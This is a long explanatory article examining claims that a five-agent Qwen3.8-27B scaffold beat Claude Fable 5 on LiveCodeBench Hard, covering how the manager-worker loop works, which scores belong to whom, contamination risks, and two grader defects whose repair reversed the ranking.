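# Five Qwen3.8-27B agents against Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard

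## What was reported in November 2026

In early November 2026, French and Spanish-language technology sites reported on a contest between two AI systems at hard programming problems. One was Claude Fable 5, a commercial language model from the American company Anthropic and one of the strongest of that summer. The other was a team of five AI agents, all running Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba makes and lets anyone download. The usual summary of the story was that the team won by 9.6 to 8.0 out of ten.

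The makers of Memdoor, a program for handing coding work to language models, ran the test behind the story. They were trying out a method published in August by a team from the firm Persis Capital. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), short for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", describes how fresh calls to one model can plan, write and check a program together through a folder of shared files. The Persis team tested the method on 100 problems. Memdoor's makers rebuilt the method with that team's own prompts and ran it on the first ten of those problems, five times each.

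The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-contest problems that researchers use to compare models. "Hard" is its most difficult group. For each problem, the model must write a program that gives the right output on tests the model never sees.

### The terms in the claim

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and whoever runs a model can cap the number of tokens in one response. Gao and colleagues set that cap at 128,000 in their main runs.

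Qwen3.8-27B and Fable 5 are both *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. This working can be very long, and it counts toward both the token cap and the bill. In the GVS5H runs, Fable 5 used about 12,000 tokens on average per attempt at a problem, and Qwen3.8-27B used about 74,000.

A *single call* is one prompt and one response. The model gets the problem, reasons up to the cap and submits a program. It can't run the program, see an error message and try again. Fable 5 got its 8.0 this way, with reasoning on at the default setting of Anthropic's service.

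A *scaffold* is ordinary software that determines which calls to make to a language model, what text to include in each and what to keep from the responses. The French and Spanish reports call it a "harness". "Agent" and "team" describe what a scaffold does with a model. Here, the scaffold repeatedly calls a single model, Qwen3.8-27B, with different instructions, and each call has no memory of earlier ones beyond what is in the shared files.

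A *pass* is one complete run over the whole set of problems. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one pass and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run several passes to measure how much the score varies. *Pass@1* is the share of problems for which the one submitted program passes every hidden test. The "1" is the number of programs submitted per problem. A scaffold may make twenty model calls before submitting its one program, so a team and a single call can both have a pass@1. With ten problems, a pass@1 of 80% means eight solved, and the November reports give scores out of ten.

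### The two models

The "27B" in Qwen3.8-27B stands for 27 billion parameters, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. Alibaba publishes them, so the model is said to have *open weights*, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without asking or paying Alibaba. A consumer graphics card can be enough. By mid-August, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) included a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 that its author had run on one, an RTX 5090.

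The agents in Memdoor's test ran Qwen3.8-27B, which is easy to confuse with the Qwen3.8 that Alibaba previewed in July. The July model has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 90 times as many. Alibaba claimed that it was second only to Fable 5, but at that point had shown no benchmark results and released no weights, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It is a closed model, which customers use by sending prompts to a company's servers and paying for the tokens. Outsiders can't download its parameters, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many there are. Fable 5 presumably has many more than 27 billion, but the "small beats large" claim depends on that presumption, and the size ratio is unknown.

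Fable 5 was ahead on other coding tests from the same months. It ranked first in the AkitaOnRails table, with 96 points. On 2 September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, published results for 17 models on 21 coding tasks, with 63 runs per model. Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of its 63 runs, or 90%, and Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 76%. Given those results, the smaller model's 9.6 to 8.0 win was unexpected. The obvious possible explanation is the scaffold, which the Qwen side had and Fable 5 did not.

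Fable 5 was also no longer the newest Fable model or the best model Anthropic sold. The Ruby on Rails results already included its successor, Fable 5.1, which solved 58 of 63 runs for $75, about half the $146 that Fable 5 cost. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, within days of the Memdoor reports.

### Memdoor and its test

The French article *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* describes Memdoor as a coding agent that also runs workflows. As a coding agent, it can read files, change code and run checks on its own. Workflows are for recurring tasks, where it helps to define in advance which steps run in parallel, which steps check the work and where the process needs approval.

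The workflow is team-solve, Memdoor's version of GVS5H and one of the examples in its public code repository. Persis Capital had released its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, and Memdoor's team copied the prompts word for word, according to the Spanish-language review *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026). The team then made five passes over the first ten problems from the paper's list of 100. The fifty attempts cost about $36 in total.

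The first ten problems aren't a random sample, so they may not resemble the other ninety. The five passes show how much a model's results on these ten vary by chance, but not how it would do on the rest.

Memdoor's test differed from the original experiment in how the model was served, as well as in the number of problems. Memdoor reached the model through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards each request to one of many hosting companies. Gao and colleagues had used OpenRouter for some of their models and came to distrust it. It does not guarantee that every host runs the same build of a model, some hosts cut responses short or dropped them halfway, and routing was the largest source of variation between runs. They therefore ran Qwen3.8-27B on their own servers. Memdoor used the original prompts and problems but not this set-up. If the difference did any harm, it probably lowered the five-agent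 team's score, but only slightly, since the team solved nearly every problem.

Blanco calls the test an independent reproduction. It was independent of Persis Capital, but the people who ran it were testing their own workflow. They publish that workflow as an example of what their product can do, so a high score is good advertising for Memdoor. This doesn't imply that their numbers are wrong, but someone with nothing to sell should repeat the test on all 100 problems.

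### Whose score is 9.6?

The 9.6 in the usual summary does not belong to Memdoor's workflow. Blanco's review has three scores where the summary has two:

| System | Model | Score out of 10 | Attempts solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| team-solve, Memdoor's workflow | Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 | 49 |
| GVS5H, the authors' own scaffold | Qwen3.8-27B | 9.6 | 48 |
| Single call | Claude Fable 5 | 8.0 | 40 |

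(The last column is plain arithmetic, on the assumption that each score is the average of five passes over the ten problems.)

The headline of the French article says the Qwen team beat Fable 5 "in a Memdoor workflow". The summary below it gives 9.6 for "the authors' harness", which is the harness from GVS5H, and 8.0 for Fable 5 in one call. It gives no score for Memdoor's workflow, so it is easy to see how the 9.6 was mistaken for that workflow's score.

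The correction changes little in the comparison with Fable 5, since 9.8 and 9.6 are both well above 8.0. It matters more for judging what Memdoor added, which was almost nothing. Memdoor solved one more attempt in fifty than the scaffold it copied.

Blanco reports the three scores correctly but compares the wrong pair. The review concludes that the small models did not really beat Fable 5 in the ten-problem test, because 9.8 and 9.6 are too close to tell apart. That is true of the two scores, but both belong to Qwen3.8-27B under different scaffolds, so the difference between them has no bearing on how either compares with Fable 5. The relevant gap is between 9.8 and Fable 5's 8.0, or nine attempts in fifty. Whether a gap of that size on ten problems means anything is a fair but separate question.

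It is less clear who produced the 9.6 and the 8.0. Five passes over ten problems make fifty attempts for one system, so three systems would need 150. Blanco's attempt count and bill cover only fifty. Gao and colleagues' paper includes the output of every run, with five passes each for the Qwen3.8-27B team and Fable 5's single call, so anyone can look up how those two did on the first ten problems without running them again. Memdoor's team therefore probably ran only team-solve and took the other two scores from the published runs.

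If that is right, the "9.6 to 8.0" result comes from ten problems in data that Persis Capital had already released. Those ten problems favor the Qwen team, since the same two systems are only two percentage points apart on the full 100. The 9.8 would be the only new number in the November story.

All three scores are second-hand. Blanco took them from the README of team-solve, the file in Memdoor's repository that explains the workflow. The French article also gives the 9.6 and the 8.0, but only Blanco reports the 9.8. Both writers probably used the same file, so their agreement is weak evidence that they copied the two scores correctly, but it doesn't show whether the test was sound.

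### The order of events

The GVS5H paper appeared on 27 August 2026, only a few weeks after Qwen3.8-27B was released. A revised version, probably with large changes, followed on 21 September. The paper's reference list gives the date on which each model's documentation was consulted. That date is 25 August for Qwen3.8-27B but 15 September for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which suggests that these two were added only in the revision. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next now has the paper's best score among the models with repeated passes and comes first in the abstract, ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, the model that the November stories are about.

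The paper's code repository, slee-persis's *GVS5H*, still has the smaller model in its title, where five Qwen3.8-27B models "match" Claude Fable 5. Memdoor's makers ran their test sometime in the following weeks, and the reports came out in early November, Blanco's on the 7th. The later French headline replaced "match" with "beat".

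## How the team of agents works

In GVS5H, the same model plays two roles, manager and worker. The manager plans and hands out tasks, and each worker carries out one task. Only a short, generic prompt determines which role the model plays in a given call. Gao and colleagues call the method "zero-shot" because they did not train any model for these roles or show it examples of how to divide up a problem.

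Since each call starts with no memory of the others, anything worth keeping has to go into a shared folder. It contains five files:

- `task.md` holds the problem statement.
- `plan.md` holds the manager's overall plan.
- `notes.md` holds ideas, findings and partial proofs.
- `solution.py` holds the current version of the program.
- `tasks.json` is a copy of the task list, kept for debugging.

The model has no tools, so managers and workers can't open the folder or run a program to see if it works. Only the scaffold can do these things. It pastes the relevant files into each prompt and saves the reply.

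### From plan to program

An attempt begins with a call to a manager. The manager receives the problem and writes a strategy of three to six sentences, plus three to six initial tasks.

The next call is to a worker, which brainstorms but doesn't write a solution yet. It identifies the main difficulty, lists possible approaches and pitfalls, adds these to the notes and proposes next steps. In programming contests the main difficulty is often speed, because the obvious program gives the right answers but takes far too long on large inputs. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, worked on one such problem, it noted in the brainstorm that the obvious check would need about 40 billion steps and named a type of data structure that would avoid this. When the same model tried the problem in a single call, its program used the slow method and ran out of time.

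The manager then merges its plan and the brainstorm into one task list. It removes duplicates, marks finished items and adds new ones. Finally, it either declares the problem done or names the next task.

A fresh worker gets that task. Its instructions contain the single-call baseline's prompt inside a preamble about being a subagent. Its message also includes the plan, the notes and the current program. The worker writes a new version of the program, rewrites the notes and suggests what remains to be done. The new notes replace the old ones, so a good idea is lost if the worker leaves it out of the notes and it isn't in the plan or the program either.

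Each time a worker writes a new program, the verifier runs it on the problem's public tests, the sample inputs and outputs that contestants can see. This step uses ordinary software and no model. The manager receives the result, including the first test that failed. If the program fails, the scaffold prevents the manager from ending the attempt by declaring the problem done, and the manager has to assign a repair or a change of approach.

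The verifier works on only 73 of the 100 problems, those where programs read their input as text. The other 27 follow the style of the practice site LeetCode, where tests call a function directly, and the verifier can't run them. For these problems, the manager can rely only on the model's own judgment. Even where the verifier works, a program can pass the few public tests and still fail the hidden ones, which a separate grader runs after the attempt.

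The loop then returns to the manager, which updates the task list and chooses again. If the manager declares the problem done and the folder contains a usable program, the scaffold submits that program. Otherwise, a last worker call, the finalizer, writes the program to submit. This includes cases where the attempt runs out of rounds, or the manager repeats a task or fails to name one.

Gao and colleagues also varied the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. They set it to 0.4 for the brainstorm and 0.3 for the plan, where some variety is useful, and to 0.2 for managing the task list and carrying out tasks. The single-call baseline also ran at 0.2.

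### Limits on the loop

The scaffold allows up to ten rounds, each with one manager call and one worker call. Including the plan, the brainstorm and the finalizer, an attempt can take about 23 calls. The attempt ends early if the manager assigns the identical task twice in a row, since that suggests it is no longer making progress.

As another safeguard, when a worker is cut off at the 128,000-token cap, the scaffold makes a short extra call to summarize the unfinished reasoning so that it isn't all lost. The summary goes to the manager. Qwen3.8-27B can't have needed these summaries often, because only 108 of its 3,235 calls under the scaffold, or about one in thirty, reached the cap.

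The plan is also limited to 4,000 characters and the notes to 8,000. At the usual four characters or so per token, the two files together can hold about 3,000 tokens. In the token counts that Gao and colleagues published for Qwen3.8-27B, the average call under the scaffold wrote about 29,000 tokens but read only about 2,300. Judging by the single-call runs, the problem and the basic instructions account for roughly 750 of the tokens read. That leaves about 1,600, or two to three pages, for the plan, the notes, the current program and any extra instructions, so nearly all of the reasoning is lost at the end of each call.

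### The original scaffold

This is the second version of the scaffold, which the paper calls v2. The original had the same loop and very similar prompts, but it differed in five ways:

| | Original | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager-worker rounds | up to 4 | up to 10 |
| Public tests | not run | run by the verifier where possible |
| Worker cut off at the token cap | no summary | summary goes to the manager |
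| Notes | each worker adds to them | each worker rewrites them |
| Size of plan and notes | unlimited | 4,000 and 8,000 characters |

The verifier is probably the most important addition. In the original, only the model that had written a program judged whether it was correct. If a worker reported success and the manager accepted the report, nothing else in the loop could show that the program was wrong.

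Gao and colleagues used the original scaffold for the five models they reached through OpenRouter, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi-K3. They ran Qwen3.8-27B only on v2. No model ran on both versions, so the published results can't show how much any of the five changes helped. They also can't show how Qwen3.8-27B would have done without the verifier, which matters because Fable 5's single call had no verifier.

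### A worked example

One of the 100 problems, abc397_g from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, describes a network of one-way roads that all have length 0. The program has to choose a given number of roads to change to length 1 so that the shortest route from the first point to the last is as long as possible.

It helps to start from a target distance and find the fewest roads that have to change to reach it. This can be rewritten as a *minimum cut* problem, which means finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no route between two points. Fast algorithms for minimum cuts have existed for decades, so a contestant who sees the connection mostly has careful programming left to do.

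Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B a single call with 250,000 tokens, almost twice the usual cap. The model reached the minimum-cut idea in its reasoning, but then went over special cases repeatedly until it ran out of tokens, without ever writing a program.

With the scaffold, the model solved the problem in five calls, each with the usual cap of 128,000 tokens. The order of the loop shows what they must have been:

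1. The manager wrote a plan, which contained the same minimum-cut idea.
2. A worker brainstormed and added to the notes.
3. The manager assigned the task of writing the program.
4. A second worker wrote it, in 3,548 characters.
5. The manager declared the problem done.

Between the last two calls, the verifier ran the program on the public tests. The program must have passed, because a failure would have forced another round.

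The model had the right idea both times, but under the scaffold the idea was in a file before any call could run out of tokens, and the worker that wrote the program had it in its prompt. The scaffold solved abc397_g in all five passes, and the single call solved it in none. Gao and colleagues picked this problem from among those where the single call failed and the scaffold succeeded, so it illustrates how the loop works but not how often the loop makes this difference.

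### What "five agents" means

The calls in a GVS5H attempt run one after another, and workers never talk to each other. A worker's output reaches the next worker only through the files and the manager's choice of task. The process is more like one programmer who forgets everything at the end of each session and starts the next one from a page or two of notes. Gao and colleagues mention five models in the title of their repository, and Blanco writes of five instances that divide a task among themselves, which could give the false impression that five copies of the model work side by side.

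The loop doesn't fix the number of agents at five. In the Qwen3.8-27B runs, the scaffold made 3,235 calls for 500 attempts, or about 6.5 per attempt. The other four models that ran on v2 averaged between 6.3 and 7.1.

"Five agents" is at best a count of calls. An attempt that goes smoothly, as abc397_g did, takes five calls, three by the manager and two by workers. Each further round adds two calls, so the average Qwen3.8-27B attempt needed less than one extra round. The "5 Humans" in the method's name may refer to these five calls, but Gao and colleagues don't say so. The name may simply be a joke about the 2025 internet debate over whether a hundred men could beat a gorilla.

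GVS5H resembles a team in one respect: its calls divide up the work. On one problem, for instance, the manager had one worker calculate the lowest possible cost and another find the alphabetically first answer with that cost. (The model there was MiniMax-M3, on the original scaffold.) But GVS5H lacks the independent views that five people would bring to a problem. Every worker after the brainstorm inherits the notes and any program so far, so a bad early decision can affect everything that follows. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding some workers that see only the problem statement, so that the manager has an independent attempt to compare with.

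*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Like the GVS5H calls, these agents shared information through a common store, in their case a database. They also had general-purpose tools, which the GVS5H workers lack.

It is less clear what "five" refers to in team-solve, Memdoor's version. Memdoor's makers copied the GVS5H prompts, so team-solve should have the same manager and worker roles. They presumably followed v2, since they compared their result with its 9.6. Team-solve could still schedule the calls differently, because Memdoor workflows allow parallel steps and several workers could in principle run at once.

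The time and cost of the test suggest that they did not. Blanco gives medians of 40 minutes and $0.39 per attempt. At $2.55 per million output tokens, the OpenRouter price that Gao and colleagues list for Qwen3.8-27B, $0.39 pays for about 150,000 tokens. Writing that many in 40 minutes requires about 64 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a single call to a model of this size. Five agents that each worked on the whole problem would have used about 370,000 tokens, at the average length of a single call. This calculation is rough, because prices and speeds vary between hosts and these ten problems may need less reasoning than average, but the figures fit a workflow that makes one call at a time, as GVS5H does. If so, the "five" in the November headlines probably came from the name and title of the original project, not from anything Memdoor's makers set up.

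### Other ways to organize a team

GVS5H is one of many systems that coordinate several calls to language models. These systems differ mostly in how they choose the next call and its input.

Some researchers train a model to do the coordinating. Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, learns to choose and direct a group of expert workers for each query. Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, learned through reinforcement (trial and reward) to design the pattern of communication between workers. A trained coordinator can learn behaviors that nobody would think to put in a prompt, but training costs money, and the coordinator may work less well with models it has never directed. The GVS5H manager is just a prompt, so Gao and colleagues could use it with ten different models, including Qwen3.8-27B within weeks of its release. They aimed partly to find out how much of the benefit of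 coordination is available without training.

Other systems fix the roles and their order in advance. In MapCoder, a 2024 system for contest problems, one agent recalls similar problems, and others plan, write and debug the program. Gao and colleagues present their method as more flexible because the manager revises the task list as the work proceeds. This flexibility applies only to longer attempts, since every attempt opens with the same four steps of planning, brainstorming, assigning and executing. An attempt that takes five calls, like the one on abc397_g, consists of only those steps and a sign-off. The Qwen3.8-27B attempts averaged 6.5 calls, so many of them can't have made much use of the manager's freedom to change course.

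The shared folder most closely resembles *blackboard* systems, where agents post their work in a common space instead of sending it to each other. In LbMAS, a 2025 design, all communication goes through one global board. ARIADNE, which like MapCoder writes contest programs, combines a blackboard with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible next steps and spends more effort on the branches that have scored well so far. This lets ARIADNE return to an earlier branch when a later one scores poorly. GVS5H keeps only one current program and one set of notes. Its manager can order a change of approach, but the next worker overwrites `solution.py`, and the scaffold has no procedure for restoring a better earlier version.

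Another family of methods fits the popular image of five agents attacking a problem together. In *sampling and voting*, a model answers the same question many times independently and the most common answer is chosen. In *debate*, several copies answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. These methods provide the independent views that GVS5H lacks. Voting is awkward for programs because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a voting system has to run them and compare their outputs. Voting also helps little when a model keeps reasoning until it hits the token cap, as Qwen3.8-27B did on abc397_g, because five attempts that end without a program leave nothing to vote on.

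## What a score on LiveCodeBench Hard measures

The questions and answers from older coding tests were on the web, so language models were often trained on them, and a high score could reflect memorization. To avoid this, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from new programming contest problems and recorded the date of each contest. Testers could then count only the problems that appeared after a model's training data ended.

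### From contest to benchmark

Most of the problems come from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder, with a few from Codeforces. Each problem includes a few public examples, and the model's program must pass every hidden test within a time limit to get any credit. The 2024 release had about 17 tests per problem.

The hidden tests are better for some problems than for others. AtCoder publishes its tests, so Jain and colleagues used those. LeetCode doesn't, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. For some recent problems, they also added inputs that had caused a program to fail on LeetCode. These tests can miss errors that LeetCode would catch, and 27 of the 100 problems in the GVS5H paper are in LeetCode's style. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the benchmark's default edition also leaves out some tests to save time, which makes unusual mistakes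 easier to miss.

The "hard" label is based on the sites' own ratings. LeetCode labels its problems easy, medium or hard. For AtCoder, Jain and colleagues originally used only the beginner contests, counted ratings from 400 to 500 as hard and excluded anything higher. Later releases must be less strict, because two of the 100 problems come from AtCoder's Regular Contests, a more advanced series. The models of 2024 could solve very few of even the original hard problems. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best, solved 4.2% of them.

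Gao and colleagues took the 100 most recent hard problems from release 6 of the benchmark, a set they call LCB-100. Each system makes 500 attempts, so one attempt counts for 0.2 percentage points of its score.

### Problems older than the models

The dates guard against contamination only if the problems are newer than the model's training data. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, around the time of the model's release, and that GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems published from November 2023, when its training data ended. Both models had probably trained on some of the older problems.

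Release 6 covers contests from May 2023 to April 2025, so no problem in LCB-100 is newer than that. Two of the AtCoder problems that Gao and colleagues mention by number come from Regular Contests. The rest come from Beginner Contests 385 to 399, which AtCoder held between December 2024 and late March 2025, so most of LCB-100 probably dates from those months.

Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B both came out more than a year later. Unless their training data stopped long before they were released, both models could have seen every problem in LCB-100, along with the solutions that contestants post afterwards. Gao and colleagues write that choosing the most recent problems limits contamination. It does compared with choosing older ones, but it offers little protection with these two models. No newer set was available, since release 6 was still the latest in July 2026.

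Developers also train models on contest problems deliberately. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, for example, describes a model trained on 24,000 programming problems with checkable answers. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, from the security company Endor Labs, reports a test of a later model in the Fable line on a different set of coding tasks. Endor Labs had to remove 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had memorized the published fix during training. This doesn't show that Fable 5 has memorized AtCoder problems, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

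Qwen3.8-27B uses 74,000 tokens per attempt and still fails a third of the time in single calls, which would not happen if both models had simply memorized the answers. Partial memorization is more plausible and much harder to detect. On abc397_g, the road-network problem, Qwen3.8-27B reached the minimum-cut idea both with and without the scaffold. It may have worked the idea out or seen it in someone's solution from March 2025.

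Contamination is a bigger problem when comparing Qwen3.8-27B with Fable 5 than when comparing one model with and without a scaffold. The same model has the same training data in both runs, but either Qwen3.8-27B or Fable 5 could have been trained on more of the problems than the other, and nobody outside the two companies knows which. Running both systems on contest problems published after August 2026 would address this. AtCoder holds new contests most weeks, so there should be enough problems.

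### A grader that kept returning the first line

Gao and colleagues read transcripts of their runs and found two defects in how LiveCodeBench grades programs. The first concerns how a program reads its input.

An AtCoder program receives its input as lines of text, through a channel called *standard input*. The first line might be a count of the numbers that follow, one per line. One way for a Python program to read these lines is `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`, which fetches the next line as raw bytes. Contestants like it because it is fast on long inputs.

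LiveCodeBench runs a submitted program inside the grader's own process, whereas a contest judge would run it separately. It also replaces standard input with a stand-in. When a program read a line through the stand-in's buffered method, the stand-in split the whole input at the line breaks and returned the first piece. It didn't track how far the program had read, so every such read returned the first line.

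Suppose a program has to add up some numbers. The input is 3, 10, 20 and 30 on separate lines, where the 3 means that three numbers follow, so the correct answer is 60. Under the defective grader, the program reads the 3 as the count and then reads that same 3 again in place of each number, so it prints 9 and fails.

Reading the input as ordinary text lines still worked, and so did reading it all at once and splitting it up, which is very common in contest code. That is probably why the defect went unnoticed. In the main five-pass runs, only 371 of 5,425 outputs with code used the defective method. The grader marked 86% of those wrong, compared with 18% of the rest. If the 371 programs had also failed at a rate of 18%, there would have been about 250 fewer failures, which is close to the number of attempts that the repair later changed from fail to pass.

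The number of points each model lost depended on its coding style. Fable 5 never used the buffered method and lost none. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, lost the most, dropping 12.6 points when it ran under the GVS5H scaffold. The Qwen3.8-27B team lost 5.4 points, or 27 attempts out of 500.

The defect did not affect the teams' own verifier, which runs each program as a separate process, where buffered reading works properly. The manager could therefore learn that a correct program had passed the public tests, declare the problem done and submit the program, only for the grader to reject it.

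Gao and colleagues repaired the stand-in so that it keeps its place in the input. They regraded the affected programs by running them as separate processes, which also fixed a related fault in how the grader handled output.

### Four problems with more than one right answer

LiveCodeBench stores one correct output for each test and requires the program's output to match it exactly. This works when there is only one right answer. Jain and colleagues meant to exclude problems with several, but they had to filter a large collection automatically, and some got through. The benchmark's maintainers already list eleven such problems, none of them in LCB-100. Gao and colleagues found four more:

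- In abc396_e, the program has to find a sequence of non-negative numbers that satisfies a set of constraints and has the smallest possible sum. Different sequences can have the same sum.
- In arc190_a, it has to cover the numbers from 1 to N with as few operations as possible, and more than one choice of operations may do it.
- In arc195_c, it has to place colored pieces on a grid so that each step from one piece to the next is a move the piece's color allows, or report that this can't be done.
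- In abc385_f, the answer is a real number, and the contest accepts anything within one part in a million.

For the first three problems, Gao and colleagues wrote checkers that test an answer against the problem's rules. The abc396_e checker confirms that the answer meets every constraint and has the same sum as the stored answer. The arc190_a checker confirms that the operations cover all the numbers and that the program used no more operations than necessary. The arc195_c checker first compares the program's yes-or-no verdict with the stored one, then checks that the program used the right pieces, put them on different squares and made only legal moves. For abc385_f, they accepted answers within the contest's tolerance.

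Each system had 20 attempts at these four problems. Fifteen of Fable 5's attempts and 13 of the Qwen3.8-27B team's failed under the stock grader but passed under the new rules, so the stock grader had been rejecting most of both systems' correct answers to these problems.

### The order reverses

The table shows how the two repairs changed Fable 5's score and the scores of the five teams in the main runs. The middle column is the stock score plus the published gain from the input repair.

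| System | Stock grader | After the input repair | After both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, single call | 87.4 | 87.4 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B team | 84.4 | 89.8 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next team | 87.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash team | 87.6 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra team | 72.6 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna team | 70.4 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

Under the stock grader, the Qwen3.8-27B team is three points behind Fable 5. After the input repair it is 2.4 points ahead, and with the new rules for the four problems added, it is two points ahead. The reversal comes entirely from the input repair, since the new rules helped Fable 5 slightly more. Whether a two-point lead is meaningful is a separate question, but without the repairs the paper could not have reported that five small models match or beat Fable 5.

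The repairs deserve scrutiny because Gao and colleagues found the defects while trying to explain their own results, and fixing the first one helped their method in the comparison that matters most. People tend to look for grading errors when a score is lower than they expected, and are less likely to look for wrong programs that the grader accepted.

Their case for the repairs is still convincing. The stock grader's function for reading the next line returns the first line every time, which anyone can check in the public code. A contest judge would accept the programs that the grader rejected because of this defect. The defect also distorts comparisons between models, because it penalizes only those that tend to read input one way. The maintainers had already recognized errors like those in the four problems elsewhere in the benchmark. Gao and colleagues also applied both repairs to every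 model, including Fable 5, and published the scores before and after.

Gao and colleagues re-ran only submissions that the stock grader had marked wrong, and only where there was a known reason to suspect a mistake, either because the submission was for one of the four problems or because its code used the buffered input or output. No pass could become a failure, so scores could only rise. They call this conservative, which is accurate in that it changes as few verdicts as possible, but it does not err toward lower scores.

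As a check, they also re-ran all 11,800 stored results, including the passes. They found 25 more correct programs but left them marked as failures. No system had more than three of these, and three out of 500 attempts is 0.6 points, too little to reverse the order again. They don't say how many passes would have become failures. Probably few would have, since the programs were written to run in an ordinary process. Neither repair fixes hidden tests that are too weak, so some wrong programs may still count as correct, for Fable 5 as well as for the teams.

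The corrected scores better measure whether the programs work, but they are no longer directly comparable with LiveCodeBench scores from the stock grader.

### Memdoor's grader

It is unclear which grader Memdoor's makers used or whether their ten problems include any of the four, though the scores give some clues.

If the grader had accepted only the stored answers, the Qwen team would have failed about three of its five attempts, on average, at each of the four problems. But Memdoor's workflow failed one attempt out of 50, and the original scaffold failed two. Probably either the ten problems include none of the four, or the grader accepted all valid answers. The programs could also have happened to print the stored answer each time, but that is unlikely.

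The input defect could have affected only the Qwen side, because Fable 5 never used the buffered method. If the stock grader was used, the teams' scores of 9.8 and 9.6 might be slightly too low. So neither defect explains Fable 5's 8.0 well, particularly if that score came from the published runs, which Gao and colleagues had already regraded. A list of the ten problem numbers would resolve most of this uncertainty.

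### Other scores with the same name

Alibaba reports a score of 90.3 for Qwen3.8-27B on "LiveCodeBench v6". The GVS5H paper reports 66.8 for a single call to the same model on LCB-100. These scores don't contradict each other because the tests are different.

The most important difference is difficulty. LCB-100 contains only hard problems, while release 6 has 1,055 problems of all three levels. In the 2024 release, 24% of the problems were hard. With that mix, a model that solved 66.8% of the hard problems and about 98% of the others would score 90.3 overall, so both figures could be right. But if more than about 29% of the problems in Alibaba's test were hard, even solving every easier problem would not bring the score to 90.3, and something else must have raised it. The token cap could be the cause, but a cap of 250,000 raised the single-call score on LCB-100 by only about three points.

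"v6" doesn't always refer to the same set of problems. Nous Research uses it for problems from August 2024 to May 2025, not for the whole release. NousCoder-14B scored 67.9% on that set, close to Qwen3.8-27B's 66.8 on LCB-100. But the two sets are different, and NousCoder-14B's was probably easier, so the scores don't show that a model half the size is just as good.

In the GVS5H paper, which tested both models on the same problems with the same grader, a single call to Fable 5 scored almost 24 points higher than a single call to Qwen3.8-27B. At the start of September 2026, the independent tester Vals AI listed Fable 5 at 89.8% on its version of LiveCodeBench, slightly below Alibaba's figure for Qwen3.8-27B. Those two figures alone would suggest that the small model could beat Fable 5 without a team. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score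 too close to the top for it to distinguish them well.

The Qwen team's 92.4 measures writing a program with some opportunity to repair it, while Fable 5's 90.4 measures writing one in a single call. LiveCodeBench tests repair in a separate category called *self-repair*, in which the model sees the test its program failed and tries to fix the program. The GVS5H verifier gives the team similar feedback during an attempt, but only from the public tests.

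### Contest problems and everyday programming

A contest problem is small and self-contained. Prompts average about 1,700 characters, less than a page, and the longest is about 4,200, according to EvalScope's *live code bench*, the documentation for another program that runs the benchmark. The prompt states everything the program must do, there is no existing code to understand, and the answer fits in one file. The hard part is finding a method that is correct and fast enough.

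Most paid programming is hard for different reasons than contest problems are. Programmers have to find the right place to make a change in a large codebase, follow its conventions and avoid breaking something else. The request may be vague, and often nobody has written tests that define success. Skill at contest problems probably helps with some of this work, but a contest score doesn't measure it.

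The Ruby on Rails project's agent test from September 2026 gives a rough idea of how the two models compare outside contests. Fable 5 led Qwen3.8-27B by 14 points, compared with 24 in the single-call results on LCB-100. The Rails test did not include the GVS5H scaffold, so it can't show whether GVS5H would have closed the gap there too. Testing that would require changes to GVS5H, because its workers have no tools and its shared folder holds only one program.

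Scores on private company code are much lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, such as fixing billing, calculating taxes or migrating customers, from codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. The code and solutions aren't on the public internet, which guards against memorization better than a 2025 contest date does. The best of the eight configurations, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding agent, completed 38.8% of its attempts, although Fable 5.1 scores about 90% on Vals AI's version of LiveCodeBench. The exact percentage may not mean much, because the sample is as small as Memdoor's ten problems and Specific Labs chose the tasks itself, but those limits alone can't explain a difference of about 50 points.

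## Whether the team beat Fable 5

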